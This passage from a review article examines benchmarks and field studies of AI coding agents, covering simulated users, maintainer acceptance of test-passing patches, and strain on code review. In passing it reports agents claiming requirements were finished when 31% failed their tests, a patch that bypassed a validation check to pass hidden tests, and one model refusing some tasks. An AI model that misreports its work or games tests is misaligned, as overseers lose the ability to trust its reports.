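| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 |

Agents that succeeded more often generally needed fewer corrections (correlation −0.92). This pattern comes from the agents at the top and bottom of the table. The four models from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.1 all needed between 1.53 and 1.59 corrections, and the two GLM models needed slightly fewer despite succeeding less often.

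The two measures also overlap by design, since an agent that gets something wrong gives the user something to correct. Still, a developer who chooses the model with the higher success rate will probably have to correct it less often. The correlation doesn't show how much of the developer's time each correction takes.

The success rates look low partly because the rubrics are strict. Even the code from the original sessions passed only about 78% of the time, partly because some rubrics include steps that a patch can't show, such as explaining the change to the user.

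### UserSWE: eight kinds of user and a test after every turn

In UserSWE (October 2026), Wu and colleagues tested 11 agents on 72 tasks. Fifty of the tasks contain one issue and come from existing benchmarks. The other 22 contain two linked issues from a project's history, and the user raises the second only after the agent has fixed the first. An agent gets up to five turns on a one-issue task and up to eight on a two-issue task.

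The simulated user's eight personas combine two ways of describing a problem with four ways of talking about its cause. For the date-export bug, a clear user writes "Exported dates are one day early" and a vague one writes "The export looks off." Either may also do one of the following:

- offer no cause
- suggest the right one ("Timezone converted twice?")
- suggest a wrong one ("Maybe the template?") and drop it if the agent gives a good reason
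- insist on the wrong one until the agent produces evidence from the code or a test.

To make the mix realistic, the team labelled 20,859 sessions from a commercial coding assistant used inside a company. Of the 13,530 sessions that changed code, 53% opened with a clear symptom and no cause, 23% with a vague symptom and no cause, and 19% with a clear symptom and the right cause. In fewer than 3%, the developer suggested a wrong cause. About three-quarters of openings described the symptom clearly, though a clear description of a symptom can still leave out much of what the developer wants.

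The team also measured how often developers moved from one persona to another between turns. It used these frequencies to draw a sequence of personas for each task before any agent ran, so every agent was given the same sequence.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol together play the user. One reads the test results and writes the user's next message, the other can rewrite it, and they swap roles between tasks. Both models are also among the agents being ranked, which could give them an advantage if they follow their own messages more accurately than other agents do, but the tests still determine whether the code works.

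#### How the score works

In one session, the user complained that the dates a program generated couldn't be saved as JSON, a common text format, and suggested an option to return them as text. The agent added the option with a fixed date format. The user then asked for a choice of format, and the agent added that. On the third turn, the user reported that calls using an argument named `pattern` still failed. The agent added the argument, and all the tests passed. The repository already used that name elsewhere, so a more thorough agent might have found the name sooner.

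Wu and colleagues score such a session with the length-discounted pass rate, or LDPR. If all the tests pass within the limit,

LDPR = (*K* + 1 − *k*) / *K*

where *K* is the maximum number of turns and *k* is the number the agent used. If the tests never all pass, the score is 0. This session used three of five turns and scored (5 + 1 − 3) / 5 = 0.6. Success on the first turn would have scored 1, and success on the fifth 0.2.

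A turn in which the agent changes no code counts as half a turn. An agent that asks one question and then gets the patch right has *k* = 1.5 and scores 0.9. One that gets the first patch wrong and the second right scores 0.8. So a question lowers the score by 0.1, and a failed patch lowers it by 0.2. If the second patch always works, guessing scores higher on average than asking whenever the first guess has more than a 50% chance of being right. For the developer in the earlier date example, the break-even point was 88%. When the chance is between 50% and 88%, an agent would get a higher LDPR score by guessing, though this developer would rather it asked.

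LDPR also doesn't measure how much the developer has to read on each turn. Claude Opus 5 changed a median of 572 lines per task, while DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash changed 184.

#### Which agent came first?

The answer depends on the number of turns. The table shows the four agents with the highest LDPR and the one with the lowest.

| Agent | Resolved in 1 turn | Within 2 turns | Within 8 turns | LDPR (95% interval) |
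|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 56.9% | 80.6% | 0.640 (0.553–0.722) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 47.2% | 76.4% | 0.593 (0.499–0.684) |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.1% | 43.1% | 80.6% | 0.569 (0.486–0.649) |
| GPT-6-Astra | 12.5% | 38.9% | 81.9% | 0.561 (0.481–0.639) |
| Kimi-K3 | 18.1% | 27.8% | 56.9% | 0.391 (0.301–0.485) |

Claude Fable 5.1 led after one turn, GPT-6-Astra led after eight, and Claude Opus 5 led on LDPR. The first-turn scores understate what the agents can do, because no agent can finish a two-issue task in one turn. Fable scored 31.9% on the first turn, but it finished 23 of the 50 tasks that could be finished by then, or 46%. It also refused some tasks, and those refusals counted as failures.

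The order of the top agents is uncertain. After eight turns, GPT-6-Astra leads by only one task, with 59 against 58 for both Opus 5 and Grok-4.6. On LDPR, the top four agents' intervals overlap heavily, but Opus 5's interval is entirely above those of the bottom four.

Two agents can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. All the agents attempted the same tasks, so Wu and colleagues also compared each pair task by task. Of the 55 pairs, 17 differed significantly on LDPR, but only 5 did on first-turn success and 5 on eventual success. Counting turns therefore helps to tell agents apart, but it can't rank all of them.

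The results broadly agree with *SWE-Together*. The five agents with the highest LDPR also had the five highest eventual success rates, and Kimi-K3 came last on both. Agents that finish more tasks usually need fewer turns, but two agents with nearly the same success rate can differ in how many turns they need. Opus 5 resolved 57% of the tasks within two turns and GPT-6-Astra resolved 39%, though both eventually reached about 81%.

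#### Does the user's persona matter?

To isolate the effect of the personas, Wu and colleagues ran four agents on the 50 single-issue tasks with a user who was always clear and always right about the cause. Users stayed both clear and right about the cause for five turns in only 0.72% of real sessions.

| Agent | LDPR with the ideal user | LDPR with changing personas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.688 | 0.668 |
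| GPT-6-Astra | 0.656 | 0.580 |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash | 0.628 | 0.562 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.428 | 0.470 |

Kimi-K3 did better with the changing personas and the other three agents did worse, but the ranking of the four stayed the same. With only 50 tasks, these shifts are too small to show that changing personas help Kimi-K3.

The team also split all 72 tasks by whether the opening message was clear or vague. Fable ranked second among the 11 agents on the clear openings and sixth on the vague ones, while DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash ranked first on the vague ones. These differences would matter to a developer who writes vague requests, but only 17 tasks had vague openings, and they were different tasks from the clear ones. DeepSeek's apparent strength on vague openings also seems inconsistent with the controlled test, where it did better with the ideal user.

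### REALCLI: similar averages, different tasks

*REALCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 101 command-line tasks, including software engineering and data analysis. Each agent worked in two settings, one with a complete specification and one with a scripted user who supplied information gradually, changed requirements and sometimes had to authorise an action. It ran every configuration three times.

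In the Claude Code scaffold, the average success rate was 47.4% when agents worked alone and 46.8% when they worked with the user. Yet 17.9% of runs changed from failure to success, and 18.5% changed from success to failure. Some of these changes would have happened even if the agents had repeated the tasks alone.

The effect on the ranking depended on the scaffold. In Claude Code, the four models that did best alone also did best with the user, with a tie for fourth place. In OpenAI's Codex scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol fell from second place to seventh as its success rate dropped from 58.5% to 49.5%. Qwen3.8 Max took second place, rising from 45.5% to 61.2%. A ranking from one scaffold may therefore be a poor guide to the ranking in another, even with the same user and tasks.

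Liu and colleagues also checked how agents behaved during the interaction. Agents passed 98.8% of the checks on following a series of changed requirements, but only 54.4% of those on keeping earlier constraints and 29.3% of those on handling conflicting instructions. They carry out the latest message well but often lose track of older ones. Agents in *SWE-INTERACT* also forgot requirements.

Even among successful runs with a user, 91% failed at least one of these checks. This figure is high partly because each task included several checks and a single failure was enough to count.

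### SWE-JOURNEY: experts get better results

The person giving the instructions can matter more than the choice of model. In *SWE-JOURNEY*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models work on 30 long tasks with four kinds of simulated user. They measured the share of fail-to-pass tests that passed at the end of the session.

| Simulated user | Tests passed | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Software architect | 78.5% | 25.9 |
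| New developer | 35.6% | 25.8 |
| Product manager | 30.5% | 7.8 |
| Non-coder | 23.0% | 13.6 |

The average score was 55 points higher with an architect than with a non-coder. The best and worst models were about 22 points apart when their scores were averaged over the four users. Eleven models also attempted the tasks with every requirement given at the start. All of them scored higher that way than with any user except the architect, whose expert guidance helped more than a complete specification.

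The gap probably overstates the value of expertise. The simulated user can run the task's hidden tests to see what is still broken, and a simulated architect can better turn the results into precise instructions. A real architect wouldn't have those tests. The product managers' sessions were also short for tasks with about 20 parts each, so some failures may involve work the user never clearly requested.

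Agents that asked for input more often did not reliably pass more tests. Claude Opus 5 asked on 55% of turns and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19%, yet they passed nearly the same share of tests (52.2% and 51.5%). Hy3 asked on 54% of turns and passed 38.7% of tests.

### SWE-CoWork: requirements spread among colleagues

In a company, the agent may need information that no single person has. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) places an agent in a simulated engineering organisation with 26 colleagues, each of whom has only part of the information. The benchmark has 101 assignments, each in a different repository. *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the agent starts with a note of about 200 words and that the key requirements are spread across an average of six colleagues.

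The two leading models passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. According to Cornelißen, GPT-6 Astra completed eight assignments and Claude Opus 5.5 completed seven, a difference too small to rank them.

As with the blockers in HiL-Bench, an agent that misses one requirement fails the whole assignment, so a large gap between the two measures is normal. An agent with an independent 63% chance of meeting each of six requirements would meet all six 6% of the time (0.63<sup>6</sup>).

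But missing information doesn't explain most of the incomplete assignments. When Xuan gave GPT-6 Astra every requirement at the start, its test pass rate rose by about 16 percentage points, yet it completed no more assignments. In the six-requirement example, raising the pass rate from 63% to 79% would have increased completion from 6% to 24%. Most assignments must therefore contain at least one part that the agent fails even when it has every requirement, or a test that rejects reasonable work.

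Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions about a work item to the colleague responsible for that item, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Agents failed to follow up when a colleague put off answering. Of the requirements they reported as finished, 31% failed their tests, and a manager who relied on those reports would have missed the failures.

People may be better than models at getting information out of a simulated user. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), where the task is to build an AI agent for a business user, people drew out 83% of the relevant requirements, compared with 65% for the best model, Claude Opus 5.

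Newer models can sometimes meet every requirement of a task. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulated 56 full workdays of general office work with 15 colleagues, and an agent succeeded only if it met every responsibility and took no prohibited action. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. An all-or-nothing test can therefore separate models widely, but these results don't show how Fable 5.2 would do on SWE-CoWork, where the work is different.

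### Do simulated users behave like people?

Simulated users can write convincingly. *SWE-Together* showed four people pairs of sessions, one with the real developer and one with a simulated user, and asked them which was real. They chose the simulated user 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a message can look human and still differ from what a real developer would have said at that point.

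*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users, who worked with the same agent on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. The simulated users behaved more like one another and were more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start, complained less when things went wrong and often rated the agent more favourably. These differences can change how often an agent succeeds.

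In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Tests with simulated users understated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

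Both studies used customer service, where a caller usually has one fixed goal, so the size of the errors may be different in coding. Their direction may also differ, because the simulated user in *SWE-INTERACT* is told to open vaguely, refuse to answer several unrelated questions at once and raise one problem at a time. These instructions make it less forthcoming than the typical simulated user and perhaps than many developers.

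The simulated user also insists on details that a real developer would either mention at the start or leave to the agent. It opens with a casual request, but its tasks come with tests that require exact function names and inputs, so it demands those later. A developer who types "The export looks off" is unlikely to object three turns later that the new function should be called `local_due_date`.

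Patience is harder to imitate. A real developer may give up, fix the bug by hand or switch to another agent. Deng and colleagues give their simulated user a confidence score that falls when the agent does badly, and the session ends if the score reaches zero. Most simulated users, though, keep going until the task is done or the turns run out. *CoworkerBench* (2026) acknowledges that its simulated colleagues may be more patient or cooperative than people.

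An unrealistic simulated user changes the order of a ranking only if it suits some agents better than others. If it raised every agent's score by 10 points, the order would stay the same. In SWE-INTERACT, Opus 4.8's score differed by 8 points between the two simulated users, while GPT-5.5's differed by about 1, which was enough to change which agent led. A lead of a few points with one simulated user is therefore weak evidence that developers would get better results from the leading agent.

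## Would maintainers accept the code that passes the tests?

METR estimated in March 2026 that maintainers would reject about half of the test-passing patches that agents from 2024 and 2025 wrote for SWE-bench Verified. The estimate is based on maintainers' reviews of the patches and adjusts for how often the same reviewers rejected human work. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the bug or broke something else, and others worked but fell short of the project's standards.

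### What a reviewer checks

Hidden tests check what the code does in a few chosen cases. A reviewer also considers untested cases and how easy the code will be for the next person to change. A maintainer might therefore reject any patch in this table, even if it exports the right date for both New York and Berlin.

| What the reviewer asks | A fault in a patch for the date-export bug |
|---|---|
| Does it solve the whole problem? | The PDF export also converts the time zone twice, and the patch leaves that alone. |
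| Does it break anything else? | The patch changes a shared date function, and payment reminders now go out a day late. |
| Does it follow the project's conventions? | The project already has a function for formatting dates, and the patch adds another. |
| Can other people read it? | An unexplained special case undoes the second conversion for US time zones. |
| Does it change only what it needs to? | The patch also renames variables in a dozen unrelated files. |
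| Are its own tests useful? | The new test uses a Berlin invoice, so it would have passed before the fix. |

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) grades patches on a similar list. FrontierCode is a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write its criteria. Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging, and the rest only affect the score.

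One FrontierCode task requires a function called `LOG_WARNING` that handles every warning a program prints. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the others directly. The output is correct because the function currently prints to the screen too. But if someone later changes the function to write to a file, the first line of each warning will go to the file and the rest will still go to the screen. This fault is a blocker under the task's criteria.

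### Tests that accept wrong patches

Some patches pass because the tests are too lenient. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) checked an early GPT-4 agent's patches for SWE-bench Verified. They judged 12.5% of the passing patches incorrect and another 9.8% incomplete.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) studied 877 passing patches from three later agents. One patch was for SymPy, a mathematics library that refuses to create points with imaginary coordinates. When users turned off automatic evaluation, SymPy wrongly rejected ordinary points such as (1, 2). The human fix corrected the check, while the agent's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. This removed the error for (1, 2) but also let SymPy accept points with imaginary coordinates, which the hidden tests didn't cover.

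To find such patches, Wang and colleagues first ran each project's full set of tests, whereas SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human pull request changed. Of the patches that passed SWE-bench, 7.8% failed a test in another file. Then they had a language model write new tests that pass with the human patch and fail with the agent's, or the reverse. These tests showed a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the patches.

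They examined 77 of these patches by hand, because a patch that differs can still be correct. They judged 22 incorrect and four correct. Half of the incorrect ones had broken something that used to work, and six had fixed only part of the problem. They couldn't classify the other 51 because the issue didn't say which behaviour the user wanted. They estimate that 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which added about six percentage points to the agents' resolve rates. The true share could be higher, since some of the 51 may be wrong too.

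*SWE-ABS* (2026) reports a higher figure. After its team strengthened the tests in Verified, 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests (19.8%) failed. The top-ranked agent dropped to fifth, though the original and new rankings still had a correlation of 0.82. Some of the failing patches may be correct, because strengthened tests can be too strict.

Between a tenth and a fifth of passing patches in these studies therefore behave incorrectly. Maintainers reject many more, because they also turn down patches that work.

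### METR's first comparison

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares tests with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff reviewed 15 of its patches and found none that a maintainer could merge without changes.

Four of the 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other code quality problems. One had a fault in its core function that the tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to get each of the four ready to merge. The original developers had averaged 1.3 hours on each task.

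These estimates are rough because they rest on four patches and METR's staff didn't maintain either project. Both projects have strict standards for tests and documentation, and an agent might do better in a project with looser ones.

### The 2026 study

For the larger study, METR recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, of which 265 had passed the hidden tests. They also reviewed 47 of the human patches that originally solved the tasks.

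METR uploaded the patches to private copies of the projects on GitHub and didn't tell the maintainers which ones came from AI. For each patch, a maintainer either accepted it or requested changes and gave a reason. The maintainers also recorded how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the patch themselves. Those times would have directly measured part of the supervision cost, but METR didn't publish them.

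#### Adjusting for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had merged every one of them. A reviewer's decision evidently depends partly on personal judgment. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the human rate:

adjusted acceptance rate = share of AI patches accepted / share of human patches accepted

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 0.34 / 0.68, or 50%. The adjustment doesn't change the test scores, because all the human patches pass the tests.

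The adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, averaged over five models. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' patches passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 34% after the adjustment. LeadDev reports that maintainers rejected between half and two-thirds of the passing patches, depending on the model.

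Minor objections from reviewers don't seem to explain the gap. METR also counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this lower standard, but the agents' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores.

#### Why maintainers rejected patches

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. Some patches didn't solve the problem in the issue, some broke other code, and some had poor code quality, such as bad style or a disregard for the project's standards. The mix varied by model:

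- Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches that didn't solve the problem.
- Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was barely higher than 3.7 Sonnet's. However, many more of its patches passed the tests and failed review only on code quality.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality.
- GPT-5 was substantially worse at code quality than the Anthropic models.

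METR also converted the results into time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests (95 tasks) | Time horizon judged by tests | Time horizon judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
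| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first whether the tests or the maintainers judge the code, but GPT-5 falls from second place under the tests to a tie for last under the maintainers. A buyer who relied on the tests would have thought GPT-5 about as good as Opus 4. The exact horizons are unreliable, because most Verified tasks take people a similar length of time and METR had to extrapolate beyond them. METR is confident only that the tests greatly overstate the horizons.

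#### Is the gap growing?

On the adjusted scale, the acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score. This would mean that tests increasingly overstate progress, but the evidence is weak. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference isn't significant at the 5% level. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the trend went the other way.

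The blog Entropic Thoughts reanalysed the acceptance rates and found that a flat line predicted the later ones better than a rising line. It concluded that language models hadn't improved at programming for over a year. Five models are too few to support that, and models can improve without raising the acceptance rate. A patch that works but needs tidying is more useful than one that fails the tests, yet both count as rejections. The post also acknowledges that nobody had measured acceptance as carefully for the models released since.

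### How well does the result hold up?

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while the human patches in the study had already been revised after review, as is normal for human developers. This gave the human patches an advantage. METR doesn't claim that agents can't pass review, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. An agent that got the comment "use the existing date function" could probably correct its patch in a minute, but a maintainer would first have to read the patch and write the comment.

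The review conditions also differed from normal work. Projects usually run automatic checks on a pull request, such as tests and style checks, but METR couldn't run them on such old versions of the code. Instead, it told reviewers that the patches had passed an automated grader. Some reviewers may have recognised the human patches, or guessed from the style which ones came from AI. METR also made the review more lenient by asking reviewers to ignore missing tests. In the 2025 comparison, every passing patch lacked adequate tests.

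The gap varied by project, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so the larger gap may reflect one strict reviewer.

METR's main analysis also assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the hidden tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected valid work. But METR hadn't chosen those patches at random, and the audits by OpenAI and by Aggarwal and Hu suggest that tests reject valid work more often than that.

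To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose a quarter of the failing patches were correct and maintainers would have accepted 40% of those, about the same share as for passing patches. They would then have accepted a tenth of all failing patches, and the adjusted gap would shrink from 24 points to about 18.

METR says that benchmarks still carry information and can help compare models, but that forecasters should treat a score as one piece of evidence about how useful an agent will be.

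### What about the models of late 2026?

The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Evidence on later models comes mostly from benchmarks that automatically grade patches against maintainers' standards, without a maintainer reading each one.

In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, and Grok 4.7 came third with 28.6%. A patch that misses any blocker scores zero, and other patches earn a share of the points, so Opus 5.5 must have cleared every blocker in at least 45.5% of its attempts.

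Cognition looks for difficult tasks, so this doesn't mean that maintainers would reject half of the model's everyday work. In the first version of FrontierCode, from June, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The October version gives more weight to thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug wherever it occurs, even if the request mentions only one place. The patch that ignored the PDF export would lose points for that.

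*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) also gives agents short requests for large changes. The median request has 148 words, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. The grading includes requirements that a patch must meet before a maintainer would merge it. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a gap that isn't statistically significant. These scores include partial credit, so they aren't the share of patches that were ready to merge. Pigott selected these tasks for difficulty too, and on 80 of the 100 tasks no model earned full credit in all five attempts.

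The same two models lead both benchmarks, so their lead is less likely to depend on one team's idea of good code. But the scores can't show whether the gap METR measured has narrowed, because neither benchmark compares maintainers' decisions with test results on the same patches.

Automatic grading of code quality often uses a language model as the reviewer. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, a model rates each patch from 0 to 2 on clarity, design and fit with the repository, where 0 means a fault that should block a merge. Such models can miss serious faults. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 review 55 plausible but wrong patches for Django. The model accepted 37 at its lowest effort setting and 25 at its highest, though overly strict tests may have mislabelled some of the accepted patches as wrong.

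Human approval doesn't guarantee that a patch is correct either. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracked 6,774 agent-written pull requests that maintainers had merged. Their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human-written pull requests in the same projects. When they were merged, the ones that would need a fix looked almost the same as the rest.

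## How much human review does agent-written code need?

Agents have made code much faster to write, but reviewers don't have more hours to read it. The maintainers in METR's study judged single patches, whereas a company has to divide limited reviewing time among all its pull requests. The main studies of companies and open-source projects show how much review the code gets and where the extra work goes. They don't directly show how much review is enough, because they don't vary the amount of review to see how many faults get through.

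### Why faster writing lengthens the queue

Suppose the team behind the billing program can review 24 pull requests a week and its developers open 20. If agents raise the number opened to 26, the queue grows by two a week. After 12 weeks, 24 pull requests are waiting, which is a full week of review work.

Waiting times also rise when reviewers can still keep up, because pull requests arrive unevenly and a quiet Monday doesn't help with a busy Thursday. In the simplest queueing model, where arrivals and review times both vary at random, the average time from opening a pull request to finishing its review is

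*W* = 1 / (*μ* − *λ*)

Here *μ* is the number of pull requests the team can review in a week and *λ* is the number that arrive. *W* is a quarter of a week, or a little over one working day, when 20 arrive, and a whole week when 23 arrive. A 15% rise in pull requests quadruples the wait but gives the reviewers only 15% more work.

Patches that are harder to read also lengthen the wait, because they lower *μ*, the number of patches the team can review each week. If *μ* falls to 21 and 20 patches still arrive each week, the wait is again a week.

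The team could accept the delay, move people from writing to reviewing, or spend less human time on each pull request. Real companies have done all three.

### What happened at firms that adopted agents

The largest study of firms is *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton. It uses data from Jellyfish, a company whose software helps managers track their engineering teams' work. The data combine GitHub activity, tickets in the issue tracker Jira, calendars and records of AI tool use.

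Chen and Stratton estimated the effect of agents by comparing firms that adopted them at different times. Suppose one firm adopts agents and its pull requests rise from 100 to 140 a week, while a firm that hasn't adopted them yet goes from 100 to 110. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, or 30 pull requests a week. This method, called staggered difference-in-differences, assumes that both firms would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Chen and Stratton argue that when a firm adopted agents depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and trials took, which has little to do with its growth. That is plausible, but adoption dates weren't assigned at random, so the firms might have grown at different rates anyway.

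The paper's results changed considerably between its August and November 2026 versions. The November figures here come from Woodruff (2026), *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. The percentages are estimated effects of adopting agents.

| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
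| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved Jira issues | Small rise, not significant | +13.7%, borderline |

The German podcast behind Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026) also gives the later sample as 655 firms, with 720,542 developers.

A Jira issue counts as resolved once the finished code is in use, so it is closer to useful output than a line of code is. The August version ruled out a rise of more than 12% in resolved issues, but the November estimate is above 12%. It is therefore no longer safe to conclude that agents leave a firm's output unchanged. Even so, pull requests rose about two and a half times as much as resolved issues.

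Larger issues don't seem to explain the gap. In the August version, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and the average prediction didn't change after adoption.

They attribute the gap to code review. In both versions, reviews took longer and drew more comments after firms adopted agents. In the August version, reviewers also sent back a larger share of changes for revision. According to Woodruff, in the November version the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. Pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, the review itself took 58.5% longer, and comments per change rose by 38.6%.

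Firms moved people towards reviewing. Chen and Stratton estimate that coding labour fell by 22.7% and review labour rose by 43.4%. Someone who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, so a firm can't easily add reviewers from outside.

Woodruff concludes that the review bottleneck is filtering out bad code. More code arrives, reviewers send back the bad parts, and the number of bug reports per developer doesn't change significantly. The figures could also mean that good code is waiting in the queue, because the gap between pull requests and resolved issues doesn't distinguish bad work that reviewers stopped from good work that they delayed. Bug reports also miss faults that nobody has noticed yet, and firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more careful than most.

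Chen and Stratton's model predicts that software output will rise by 57.8% by 2031 if reviewing continues to improve at its current pace, and by 341.4% if it speeds up as fast as coding. A five-year projection from a period of such rapid change is very uncertain, but the difference gives managers a strong reason to cut review time, whether or not the quality of review improves.

### From commits to releases

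*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found an even larger gap between code and finished software among individual developers. The study combined the GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with records of their AI use, and matched developers who took up each kind of tool with similar ones who hadn't. Autocomplete raised commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

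The number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. Quartz (2026) reports that with the latest tools, releases rose by 20% while lines of code rose by 741%. On either figure, most of the additional code didn't lead to additional releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the two are useless except in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and higher values mean that more of one can make up for less of the other. If AI and human work had equal weight, which is an assumption made here for illustration, an elasticity of 0.25 would give

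*Y* = (½*A*<sup>−3</sup> + ½*H*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

where *Y* is output, *A* is the work that AI speeds up and *H* is the work that people still do, all starting at 1. Raising *A* by 180%, to 2.8, while *H* stays at 1 raises output by 24%. Even if *A* became infinite, output would rise by only 26%. Under these assumptions, almost all further progress would have to come from the human part.

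Review is only part of that human work. People also decide what to build, test it with users and prepare releases, so the study doesn't show that reviewers account for the whole gap. It also relies on public repositories, and many web services update continuously without publishing a release on GitHub. However, Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern in four app stores, where the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage didn't rise.

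### A company that doubled its pull requests

Some companies have avoided a backlog of pull requests by giving each one less human attention. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026.

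The company reached its target in the tenth month. Some of the increase occurred across all developers at once and may have had causes other than AI, so He and colleagues estimated that AI raised each developer's output to between 1.5 and 2.1 times its earlier level. They found little sign that developers had cheated by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the pull requests got larger.

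| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of developers also grew, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had twice as many pull requests to review. If average pull request size grew as much as the median, each reviewer faced about 3.5 times as many changed lines.

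People reviewed a smaller percentage of pull requests than before, as the table shows, but a larger number. For every 100 pull requests the company had handled before, it now handled 310. People reviewed about 211 of those, up from 89, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without a comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number of approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

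#### Did quality suffer?

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written work, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which would probably have shown up in these figures.

A slower decline in code quality might not have shown up in the number of reverted changes. Someone has to notice a fault before anyone can undo the change, and with agents it may be quicker to write another patch than to undo the first. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, while pull requests overall rose to 1.8 times theirs. Without records from the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the added fixes were for old bugs or new ones. In the open-source projects that *Who Finishes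 the Job?* followed, merged agent-written pull requests needed later fixes more often than human-written ones.

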